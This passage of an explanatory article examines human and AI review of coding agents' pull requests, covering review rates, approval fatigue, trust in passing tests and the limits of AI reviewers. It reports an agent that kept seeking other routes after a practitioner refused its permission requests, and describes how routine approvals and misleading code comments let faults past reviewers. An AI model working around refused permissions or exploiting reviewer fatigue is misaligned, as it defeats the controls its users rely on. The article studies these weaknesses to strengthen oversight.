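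Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the 263 fixes to agents' merges came from the same agent. Within a project, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. An edit that took the agent many attempts probably deserves a closer reading, even if the final version looks tidy.

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. But in projects that also had human pull requests, agents' work was slightly more likely than people's to get a review, and a person took part about equally often. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's work. The other human comments on agents' work included some as brief as "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

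*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects. Of these, 6,519 began with a person reviewing an agent's code, and they were 11.8% longer than the conversations about human code. The extra length may reflect greater care, but some of the extra messages were wasted. In one conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't.

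Reviewers asked about the purpose or reasoning behind a change in 17% of their opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% for human code. That is worrying if it means they assumed the agent had understood the request.

### When the number of proposals doubles

These studies don't reveal how many faults reviewers miss, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why volume matters. Suppose agents submit N proposals and a share f of them are faulty. Types catch a share t of the faults, and the reviewer finds a share r of the rest. The number of faulty proposals that get through is

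N × f × (1 − t) × (1 − r)

| Invented numbers | Normal volume | Double volume |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty proposals | 200 | 400 |
| The type checker catches | 120 | 240 |
| Faults left for the reviewer | 80 | 160 |
| Reviewer's find rate | 60% | 30% |
| The reviewer finds | 48 | 48 |
| Faults that get through | 32 | 112 |

When the number of proposals doubles, the type checker catches twice as many faults, but the reviewer still finds 48, as might happen if they had no more hours to spend on review. As a result, 3.5 times as many faults get through.

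To get back to 32 with better types alone, the shop's types would have to catch about 354 of the 400 faults, or 89%. That is unrealistic if many of the faults are misunderstandings. The shop could reach 32 more easily by having its agents submit less, for instance by not asking them for changes that nobody has time to read.

### Approval fatigue

Frequent requests for approval can also lower the share of problems a reviewer finds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imagined safeguards for the same agent, one that asks for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. It argues that by the three-hundredth routine request, the person clicks "Approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through, so the safeguard that asks more often gives worse protection.

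Incident reports suggest that this happens in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it can run anything in the script. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

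Warning people about the risk doesn't seem to be enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve.

Plan approval and sandboxes both reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another remedy, a program that screens the agent's actions and asks the user only about the risky ones. This could provide good security with few interruptions, but the paper found no product that used it.

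*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that Claude Code has an auto mode intended partly to reduce fatigue, while Copilot CLI and Codex let users grant permission for a whole session. It also shows a weakness of permission requests, because when one practitioner refused several, the agent kept trying other ways to do the same thing.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that several sources now favour matching oversight to the length and stakes of the task. The shop could let its agent look up orders freely, set a daily limit for small refunds and ask an employee about large ones. When Wu and colleagues' respondents described what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of their answers were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions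 or a way to undo those actions.

### Trust in a passed check

A passed check can also make reviewers less careful. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers who found an agent's code hard to follow sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. Tests can miss errors, as with the refund edit, which passes its test but still gives back almost the whole fee.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, but they reported much the same range of checks for both. They wanted credible evidence that the change worked and a person who would take responsibility for it.

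The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study had a better remedy. She told them, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and had the agents recreate the failure that a test was meant to detect, to confirm that the test would then fail. The shop's reviewer could do the same by setting the fee to zero, which would change the receipt from 4,500 cents to 5,000 and should make the test fail. Adding a deliberate type error to the same file would show whether the type checker examines it. It would also help if each proposal listed what the checks didn't cover, such as repeated refunds on one order.

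### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

AI reviewers don't get tired, and the best ones now find many real bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to public projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. In its first five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed before merging.

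If an AI reviewer did as well on the 112 missed faults in the invented example, about 40 would remain. The shop should probably expect it to catch fewer, because performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large company codebases, where reviewers more often needed to know things that the edit itself didn't show. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

False alarms use up some of the attention that an AI reviewer saves. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs. At the doubled volume in the example, with 1,600 sound proposals, those rates would produce 32 to 944 false alarms. In Zhong and colleagues' data, projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian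 and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI help increased the number of minor problems reviewers found but not the number of serious ones.

An AI reviewer may also make the same mistake as the author. If one model misreads the shop's request, a second copy of it may well do the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Many projects do nothing to avoid this. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 872 of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

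The author's explanation can also mislead an AI reviewer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, every model approved a faulty condition because both a code comment and the pull request description said it was correct.

The evidence is mixed on whether having a different model review the work helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written this material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7%. However, this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may have been the better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews. Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews from three different models worked no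 better than combining three from one model.

A weaker reviewer can even do damage. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program. The table shows the percentage of solutions that passed their tests:

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
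|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. The shop should therefore use the strongest reviewer it can get, choosing one from another AI developer if it is equally good, and have it comment on the code without rewriting it.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the AI reviewer should instead compare the code with a specification written by people. It cites an industrial trial in which this made developers 90.9% more likely to adopt the reviewer's suggestions than those of an ordinary AI reviewer. Adoption doesn't prove the suggestions were right, but a specification lets the reviewer judge the code against something other than the author's own account.

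For the refund edit, the shop could write down the rule that a customer who returns an unwanted item never gets back more than 90% of the price, however many requests they make. An AI reviewer could then try sequences of requests until it found the one that refunds 4,995 cents. The manager has to decide whether the shop should charge the fee on a gift that arrived two weeks late.
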